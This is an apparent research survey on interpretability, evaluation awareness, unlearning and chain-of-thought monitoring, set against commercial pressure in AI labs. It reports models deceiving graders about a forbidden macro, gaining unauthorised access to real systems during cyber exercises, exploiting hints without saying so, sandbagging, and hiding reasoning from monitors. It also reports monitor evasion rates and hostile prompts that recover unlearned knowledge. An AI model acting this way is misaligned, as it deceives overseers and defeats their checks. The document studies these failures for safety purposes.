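The verbaliser is also a language model, so it can add inferences of its own. In the auditing game, the researchers built it from a copy of the model with the planted goal, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. When it mentioned the study, it may have been reading the activations or drawing on its own memory. Either source is equally useful for finding the goal, but an explanation drawn from memory may not be faithful, because it could be correct about the model in general and wrong about the specific moment being explained. A linear probe is much less able to add information that isn't in the activations.

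One way to test an explanation is to edit it. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after giving it instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector. This is fairly good evidence that the model was using what the explanation described. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

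### Newer models

Anthropic has continued to examine models' internals in later audits. In its April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, it again measured and tried to suppress the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. During training, that model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. An NLA's explanations described the line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had not written that this was its aim. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

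*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two newest models as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the audit, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence links the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

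As Cheema objects, these scores do not show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reader who learns that awareness shaped choices in 43% of transcripts cannot tell how far to discount the other results. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was crude, but it did quantify the effect.

People must still decide what to do with such findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's alignment assessment as part of an argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but acknowledges that Claude may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but complains that Anthropic's risk ratings ultimately depend on "vibes".

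### Would a product team have built these tools?

A product team would certainly have wanted to fix the replies in Russian, because customers notice such a fault and the team could check a repair by counting replies in the wrong language. But it would probably not have invented NLAs to do this. Once somebody suspects the training data, a simple program can look for prompts and replies in different languages. The NLA prompted that suspicion, which is valuable, but it is hard to justify funding such work in advance.

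The computation NLAs require is also hard to justify. Training one for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million. The researchers regard doing this for much longer transcripts as impractical. Rakuten needs a check that uses little computation because it runs on every message, whereas an auditor can read a few transcripts closely. Investigators can do the same after something has gone wrong, as in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

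A product team would have even less reason to suppress a model's awareness of tests. No customer wants a model that behaves worse, and a team that measured success by test scores would have been satisfied with 0%. Customers still benefit from the experiment, because they need to know whether the model will keep behaving well outside the tests. A bank that buys the model could not run the experiment itself, so it has to trust a company that is auditing its own product. In this case, the company did publish a result that made the product look worse.

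The audits do not fit the claim that commercial demand draws methods away from safety. NLAs are somewhat less rigorous than earlier interpretability methods, since the verbaliser is itself an opaque language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accepted this largely because auditors doing safety work needed readable hypotheses about strange transcripts. The tools can still be used in product work afterwards, because the researchers released their training code and finished NLAs for several open models. An engineer at another company can now use one to find out why a chatbot answers in the wrong language.

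## Tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause

Anthropic's auditors explained the Russian replies by finding faulty examples in the training data. Product explainability and safety interpretability probably overlap most in this kind of debugging, because an engineer and a safety researcher can both start from something a model did and ask what to change. In 2026, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in language models to the training examples that produced it, and Anthropic tried to work out why its own models had caused harm during cybersecurity exercises.

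### Reading a dataset before training on it

Developers often shape a language model's behaviour with *preference training*. The dataset pairs each prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the model more likely to answer in the preferred way. In theory, the ideal result is

π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

where π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, and β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first, and one has a reward that is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, training makes that response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. The reward is a single number, so this happens whether people preferred the response because it was correct or because it contained an official-looking link.

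In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such lessons before training. They worked mainly with Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 published with its Olmo models. Ai2 also publishes its training recipes and intermediate versions of each model, so the Goodfire researchers could change one step and compare the result with the official model.

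Before preference training, they first ran a model over the responses and recorded which SAE items were active. An SAE often splits one idea among many narrow items, so they grouped items that tended to be active together. They also grouped the response pairs by topic. For each pair, an item scored +1 if active only in the preferred response, −1 if active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged these scores over each group of items, then compared the average within a topic with the average outside it.

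For example, suppose that in pairs about crime fiction, items for complying with dangerous requests are active only in the preferred response 60% of the time and only in the rejected response 10% of the time. Their average score is +0.5. If the average in the rest of the dataset is +0.1, the difference of 0.4 suggests that training will make the model more likely to comply with dangerous requests framed as crime fiction. The comparison with other topics is necessary because preferred responses may be longer and activate more items of every kind.

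The researchers then trained the model and measured what had changed. For groups of items across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (*R*² = 0.9). Predictions about particular types of prompt were less accurate (*R*² = 0.58), partly because one type might make up only 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts may be worse.

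*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* by Sun, Conmy and Engels provides separate support for the idea. They predicted changes in an Olmo model's values from differences in activations between responses, with a rank correlation of 0.74. They also found that safety-related values weakened during preference training.

Goodfire's method traced a similar loss of safeguards to individual preference pairs. Many of these presented a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. However, preference training also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so the developers presumably wanted part of the shift towards compliance.

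Some of the other discoveries were stranger. Preference training taught the model to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions and to invent web links in answers about sensitive topics. It also made the model more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reasonably asks how anyone would have thought to write a test for this kind of fan fiction.

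### Changing what the model learns

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to stop a model learning an unwanted trait. Developers can filter out the examples that teach it, or steer the model towards the trait during training so that it has less reason to learn it. They can also add an instruction that asks for the trait during training and remove the instruction afterwards. The fourth method, *reward shaping*, changes the reward to

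*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*

where *s* measures how strongly a response shows the trait, according to an SAE item or a probe, and λ sets the size of the correction. If half of the one-point advantage in the earlier example came from the link, subtracting that half would leave the response e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, instead of 7.4 times.

The researchers first planted some traits to see if the methods could remove them. After they rewrote 5% of the training data to mention goblins, about half of the model's answers to benchmark questions mentioned goblins too. All four methods substantially reduced this. But goblins are easy to detect because a few words identify them, and filtering out individual tokens worked less well on broad traits such as cheerfulness.

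The researchers tested ways to repair the lost safeguards on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two of them Olmo models. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much, though apparently not all, of the general accuracy gained from preference training. A stronger correction increased safety, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to give up for it.

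The methods often affected more than their target. Attempts to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually made the model use fewer emojis and tables too. Corrections based on SAE items were more precise but removed less of the habit. Formatting side effects were easy to count, but a developer who corrected something like overconfidence might change other traits without noticing.

Rare behaviours were harder to fix. For four of them, including the fan fiction and the physics flattery, the best method reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Even after that reduction, the model invented more links than it had before preference training.

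Finding the responsible examples may not be enough, as the fan fiction case shows. After the researchers removed the matching pairs and retrained the model, preference training still made it somewhat more inclined to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. The removed pairs did reward the behaviour, but the model had already learned it, and other pairs may have strengthened it.

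A developer can confirm a suspected cause only by removing it, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. In related work on the older OLMo 2 models, Goodfire ranked preference pairs by their suspected contribution to a harmful behaviour, removed or reversed the top 30,000, and retrained.

### Why Claude caused harm

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It described three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic initially regarded these three as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had withdrawn this explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it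 believed.

An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident, so the company widened the search to roughly 481 million. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Because the filter looked for a known symptom, it would have missed a model that deceived someone without leaving any sign of internet access.

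To find out why the models acted as they did, the researchers studied three incidents in depth. They read the models' written reasoning, paused the transcripts to ask the model questions, and edited them and reran the model from the same point. They also examined activations with NLAs and with a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

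Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. During its incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated the incoming information as a sign of the real internet. But when separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same information piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the longer task biased its interpretation.

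Editing the transcripts showed that mistaken belief did not fully explain the behaviour. With stronger evidence at one decision point that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, much as before. Telling the model outright that the system was real stopped it from taking the original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and was willing to risk harm to finish its task.

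Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission to engage with it. Further evidence that the target was real barely changed how often the model engaged with it (67%, compared with 69% without that evidence), whereas a notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%. Teaching the model only to distinguish real systems from simulated ones would not have corrected its assumption that it had permission.

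### What the internal evidence added

The researchers used the internal methods to test whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote. Its reasoning called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and the NLA explanations for 44 of these (19%) indicated that something was real. Using the template lens, the researchers found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing a simulation, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Both results are consistent with unspoken doubt, but NLA explanations can contain made-up details and the template lens difference is small.

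NLAs also described some of the models' answers as rationalisations. They did so consistently for 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. As Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument for continuing, so an explanation such as "building a justification" might describe only the text.

The researchers tried to rule out a false signal in an unreleased research model. They found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but continued anyway, and no reliable sign in answers in which it chose to stop. But the comparison may be weak, because the model continued in all but 15 of the 225 answers in which it said it would not attack real targets. If those 15 were the comparison group, the same 5% rate would produce no signs about half the time.

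Anthropic treats the internal evidence as weakly suggestive and trusts the models' reasoning and answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the edited transcripts seem to be the best evidence, because they show which changes altered the models' actions. Editing transcripts, like the loan experiment, requires no access to activations. The internal methods did address whether the models doubted their own explanations, which the edited transcripts could not.

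### Looking for a cause in training

Knowing a model's reason for acting does not by itself tell a developer what to fix. Anthropic found no single root cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them.

The best lead was a set of exercises that taught models to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation, so the company chose it.

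Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with more of the exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it doesn't establish that including the early versions would have prevented the incident.

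This is also one of the clearer examples of a commercial consideration working against safety. The company expected users to prefer the more usable model, and safety suffered. But the decision was about which model to release, so it is only indirect evidence that commercial considerations shift interpretability methods away from safety.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and caused harm less often even when they reached that conclusion. This improvement is encouraging, but they caused severe harm only after correctly calling the environment simulated. The test therefore can't establish how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

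### Faults that nobody has reported

Goodfire's study of lost safeguards and Anthropic's investigation both started from a known problem and aimed to find something to change. Goodfire had the easier task because it could inspect the preference pairs and retrain small models, while Anthropic had to explain a few long transcripts from models trained on many different exercises.

Safety researchers also need to find faults before anyone notices a symptom. Goodfire's method does this to some extent, because it found the fan fiction, which nobody had reported. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for developing models, so a company that buys the tool to improve a chatbot might also discover a safety problem. This supports the view that commerce can fund tools for both purposes.

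But the method is used to find ideas that distinguish preferred from rejected responses, and someone has to recognise a suspicious pattern among them. A hidden goal might develop from many rewards that each look harmless and never appear as one odd group of examples. Anthropic's pre-release audit also did not reveal the severe misbehaviour seen in the incidents, because the company had never tested the combination of conditions in which it occurred.

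### Knowledge that is hidden instead of removed

A repair can also remove the symptom while leaving its cause in place. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Developers commonly check it by asking the model questions about the subject and seeing whether its score falls to the level of guessing.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning and found that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that some models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer,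 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The researchers found that the knowledge was hidden in two broad ways. Some methods disrupted the model's processing whenever it read about cybersecurity, and others suppressed the answer shortly before the model produced it. In several models, reversing the changes to a few neurons restored some correct answers. Training had produced these effects, so the models were not pretending to be ignorant.

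A product team might reasonably accept such a repair, because the score has fallen and ordinary users no longer receive the dangerous answers. A safety researcher would ask whether a determined person could recover the knowledge, especially if the model's weights can be downloaded. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts. Accuracy on other facts, which the models could not have inferred from those examples, returned to 88% of its original level.

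Some products have to meet the stricter standard too. A company that promises to delete a customer's data needs to do more than stop the model from mentioning it in ordinary conversation. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models seemed to have forgotten information until researchers changed the questions. *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026) reports that hostile prompts succeeded in 72.8–84.3% of attempts after unlearning by fine-tuning, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

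It is easier to show that knowledge remains than to show that it has gone. If undoing a small change brings back the right answers, the model must have kept some of the information. But the nine models that did not rank most of the right answers first may still contain the knowledge in a form that this test missed. *Compared to What?* (2026) tried internal tests of this kind on models in which facts were known to be present, absent or suppressed. When applied to real unlearning methods, the tests gave conflicting results. A developer who runs a single probe and finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence of removal.

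Suppressing a subject during a model's initial training may work better than unlearning it afterwards. *DETER* (2026) reports that early suppression made the knowledge substantially harder to restore by fine-tuning, with limited damage to other abilities. Some knowledge is useful to legitimate users, so deleting it may be undesirable. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio that aims to restrict dangerous knowledge while keeping it available to people the developer trusts. The developer would have to test whether an untrusted user could turn the knowledge back on.

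## Visible reasoning as a product feature and a safety check

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought without the special tools needed to test for hidden knowledge. Companies show customers some version of it as a feature, and they also use monitors to search it for signs of misbehaviour. If commercial demand damages safety methods anywhere, it should do so here, because the product and the safety check depend on the same text.

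### How a model learns to write its reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and every token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore use its own text as working memory, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper. Given a prompt *x*, a reasoning model first writes some reasoning *r* and then an answer *a* that depends on both:

P(*r*, *a* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *r*)

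Developers train this habit mainly by reinforcement. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. A general form of the reward is

reward = *R*(*a*) − *c*|*r*| + *g S*(*r*)

where *R*(*a*) scores the answer, |*r*| is the number of tokens of reasoning, *c* is a charge for each token, and *S*(*r*) is a score for the reasoning itself, with weight *g*.

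In the simplest case, *c* and *g* are both zero. The reasoning then only has to help the model reach good answers, and nothing rewards it for describing how the model reached them. A positive *c* rewards brevity. If a correct answer earns 1 and *c* is 0.0001, leaving out 2,000 tokens is worth as much as a 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of being right.

The labs say they avoid a positive *g* because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still did not train on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra calls keeping reasoning monitorable a core goal of the company's research.

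### What customers see

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed customers a summary instead of the raw reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning protects a competitive advantage because a rival can train its own model on reasoning it can read. For monitoring, OpenAI wanted the model to write freely, which meant not training the reasoning to follow content policies or please users, and it did not want customers to read the unfiltered result.

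Anthropic at first showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, with a warning that it might not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answers. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began using a smaller model to summarise long reasoning, partly to prevent misuse. Google introduced reasoning summaries for Gemini in the same month and presented them as a clearer format. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek's R1 can still read the full reasoning text.

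A summary can be less faithful than the reasoning it summarizes, because it may omit the real cause of an answer even when the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions the real cause 40% of the time, and the summary keeps that detail in 70% of those cases. The customer then reads the real cause only 28% of the time. Summaries can also be missing entirely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found up to 80% of them missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's own monitors instead read the raw reasoning together with the model's actions, and they cover all use of Astra with tools, by both staff and customers.

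A model's raw reasoning can reveal more than the output the customer receives. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* describes a test in which Anthropic had models continue a transcript that already contained small attempts to compromise a research project. Claude Mythos Preview continued the attempts in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, it was much more likely to produce outputs that misrepresented its reasoning. A monitor with access to the reasoning had a good chance of finding a problem that someone reading only the outputs could have missed.

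Hiding the reasoning also removes a commercial pressure, because a company has little reason to train reasoning to be polite or tidy if customers never see it. The secrecy that protects OpenAI from competitors therefore probably protects the safety check as well, though it limits what outside evaluators can check. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. It found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples. It compared this with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could read the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days while assessing the model's ability to do AI research.

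### Hints that models used without saying so

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another placed the answer in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

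The researchers also trained models on tasks where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but on most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Reading the reasoning on those tasks would therefore have missed nearly all of the reward hacking.

METR repeated this kind of test in August 2025 with hints that were harder to use. When a hint was too complicated for the model to use without writing out its steps, the reasoning nearly always showed the model using it. METR also found that a monitor could often tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer, even when the model did not state this. It concluded that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful.

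Both findings can be right. A model can act on a hint such as "the professor thinks it's C" in one step, without writing anything. If a hint gives the answer only after a page of algebra, the model has to write the algebra, and a reader will see it. Faithfulness requires the written reasoning to include even small influences on an answer, whereas monitorability requires only that an observer can catch the misbehaviour they are worried about. A model planning a long campaign of sabotage would presumably need to write down much of the plan.

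OpenAI tested this idea on Astra by telling it to work on a software task while secretly solving a maths problem and hiding the answer in the code. The researchers picked problems that normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that read its reasoning and actions noticed every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

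Visible reasoning works as a safety check only while a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task. A loan applicant's religion can already sway a decision without appearing in the reasoning, because the model can take it into account without writing anything down. As models become able to do more without writing, more serious behaviour can also be missing from the reasoning.

### How much less Astra reveals

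To measure monitorability, OpenAI has a second model examine what Astra did and answer a question about it, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The score essentially multiplies two rates:

score = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

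When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. It also generally scored lower on Astra when it had access to everything. It scored higher on Astra when it saw only actions, partly because Astra was worse at hiding things. In one test, both models hid confidential figures in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

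Other tests measured what Astra could do if it tried to evade a monitor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions about how to reason, in passages of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed instructions about how to reason (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
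| Wrong answers given on purpose that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after the model was told to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The first two rows measure *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request. For example, the researchers asked Astra which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when they knew someone was monitoring them, which was reassuring at the time.

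The third row is the most relevant to METR's argument. Astra may be able to solve some maths problems without writing out the steps, where Sol had to write them out. AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure could be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Even half that figure would be more than four times Sol's.

The last row comes from a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, in which OpenAI used a monitor built to detect it. The first layer of OpenAI's ordinary production monitor caught almost none of these wrong answers from either model, so Sol was safer only with a monitor designed for sandbagging.

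Astra also hid its reasoning without being told to. In one experiment, researchers told it to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. They then told Astra that such a monitor was watching, but didn't ask it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote much less, and some of the successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack, because an attack on a server is easy to recognize from the actions.

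OpenAI defends the release by saying that Astra behaves better. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. But a model that is harder to monitor should receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious misbehaviour and Astra misbehaved at least as often, it must have missed more than half of Astra's. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting cloud data, and more plausible for quiet deception.

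Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and it found that Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing its reasoning out. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing".

### Is the customer to blame?

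Customers want speed. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI advertises that Astra completes a set of computer tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with about 75 for Sol. Reasoning also costs money, because providers generally bill it as output. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 40 cents. Speed need not harm monitoring, though. Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than the previous version, and a model that writes faster can still write just as much reasoning.

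At the medium setting, Astra's reasoning is substantially shorter than Sol's, and more often empty or nearly so. OpenAI attributes most of the fall in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning to this difference. Such an effect can be large. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when the reasoning is long and 40% when it is short. If the share of short reasoning rises from 20% to 60%, the monitor's overall catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, even though its rates for long and short reasoning haven't changed.

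On several tests, the gap between the models largely closed once OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length. The exceptions were a test of destructive actions and one in which a patient's stated opinion influenced the answers to health questions, so shorter reasoning can't explain the gap on those two. In the health test, Astra's answers shifted with the patient's opinion, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent, much as the models' reasoning had in Chen and colleagues' study.

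It also isn't clear why Astra writes less. A length penalty during training would have this effect, and so would greater ability, since a more capable model can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Comparing passages of equal length does not separate these causes. A developer could do so by training two copies of a model to the same accuracy, one with a length penalty and one without, and testing how well a monitor can read each one's reasoning.

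The evidence for pressure to make reasoning presentable is weaker still. In one coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the rule. Polishing might produce this sort of euphemism, but OpenAI does not think it was necessarily deliberate. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases, whereas reasoning shaped to please customers would presumably be easier to read.

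The known lapse in the rule against training on reasoning doesn't seem to have had a commercial motive either. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the code that calculated rewards accidentally had access to the chain of thought in roughly 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, so *g* in the earlier formula may not have been zero in those cases. Anthropic does not know how much this affected the model. The accident may not explain the macro case, in which Mythos Preview apparently meant to mislead a grader but never wrote that down, because a model can also leave things out without being trained on its reasoning.

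Greater ability is the best-supported explanation. AISI's maths test allowed no written reasoning, so Astra could not have done better on it just by being brief. OpenAI also found that controllability rose with the ability to work without reasoning, and its earlier research had found higher controllability in larger models. Unusually, Astra's controllability rose substantially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is "fairly confident" that the cause was not any significant direct grading of the reasoning.

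Some critics suspect that Astra's design contributed to its loss of monitorability. Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a technique in which activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, so that it can do more computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* doubts OpenAI's claim that this had little or nothing to do with the loss. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in *controllability*. Even if that is true, recurrent depth could still help Astra solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which is the effect one would most expect it to have.

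Ability and brevity overlap as causes, because penalizing length would also push a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Customers pay for ability, so in a loose sense commerce drives both. But a laboratory with no customers would have the same problem if it built an equally capable model. On present evidence, product pressure probably contributes by shortening the written reasoning, but nobody has measured how much, and it would be wrong to treat it as the main cause.

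OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, and it is looking at monitors that read activations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo, an outside evaluator, will work inside the company to assess claims that include whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI also has no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. Some customers would presumably pay for faster answers, but without reasoning to read, monitors could use only the model's actions and outputs.

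## Two research teams change direction

Monitors that read activations depend on research into what activations mean. Two leading teams in that field, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have changed their aims. Both used to try to *reverse-engineer* neural networks, which means working out in full how a network's parts produce its behaviour. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned to more practical goals, and Anthropic's announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026.

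Both teams belong to companies that sell AI, so commercial pressure is an obvious possible reason for their change of direction. If it were the main reason, one would expect the teams to have moved towards problems that customers care about. One would also expect research aimed at full understanding to do worst at a company whose business is selling interpretability.

### How researchers scored sparse autoencoders

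DeepMind's change of direction began with disappointment over sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's training balances the error in *Dz*, its reconstruction of the activations *h*, against the activity of its dictionary items. Researchers compared finished SAEs in much the same way, by plotting the error against the average number of active items. They considered a new design progress if it lowered the error without increasing that number.

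To give the error some meaning, researchers often put the reconstruction back into the language model and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. A common score was

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "zeros" means replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.3 and the loss with zeros is 12. The score is 9.7/10, or 97%. That sounds excellent, but zeros wreck the model, so almost anything looks good beside them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a harsher comparison. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better at prediction than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

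Even a fair measure of error can't show whether the dictionary items match the concepts a model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged on the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024) that they lacked a "gold-standard method" for judging an SAE's quality.

An SAE with a better score can even be a worse tool. Suppose a model represents religion in general and Catholicism along two perpendicular directions, and a text about a Catholic applicant activates both with strength 1. An SAE with a separate item for each direction reproduces the activations exactly, with a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single item pointing halfway between the two directions, with strength √2, also reproduces them exactly, but its penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged item, and the "religion" item does not activate on texts about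 Catholics. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. An auditor who checked a loan model by watching the "religion" item would miss every Catholic applicant.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They expected SAEs to have an advantage over a plain probe, which can use every number in *h* and may fit accidental features of its training examples. A probe limited to a few dictionary items should have to rely on the concept itself, and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

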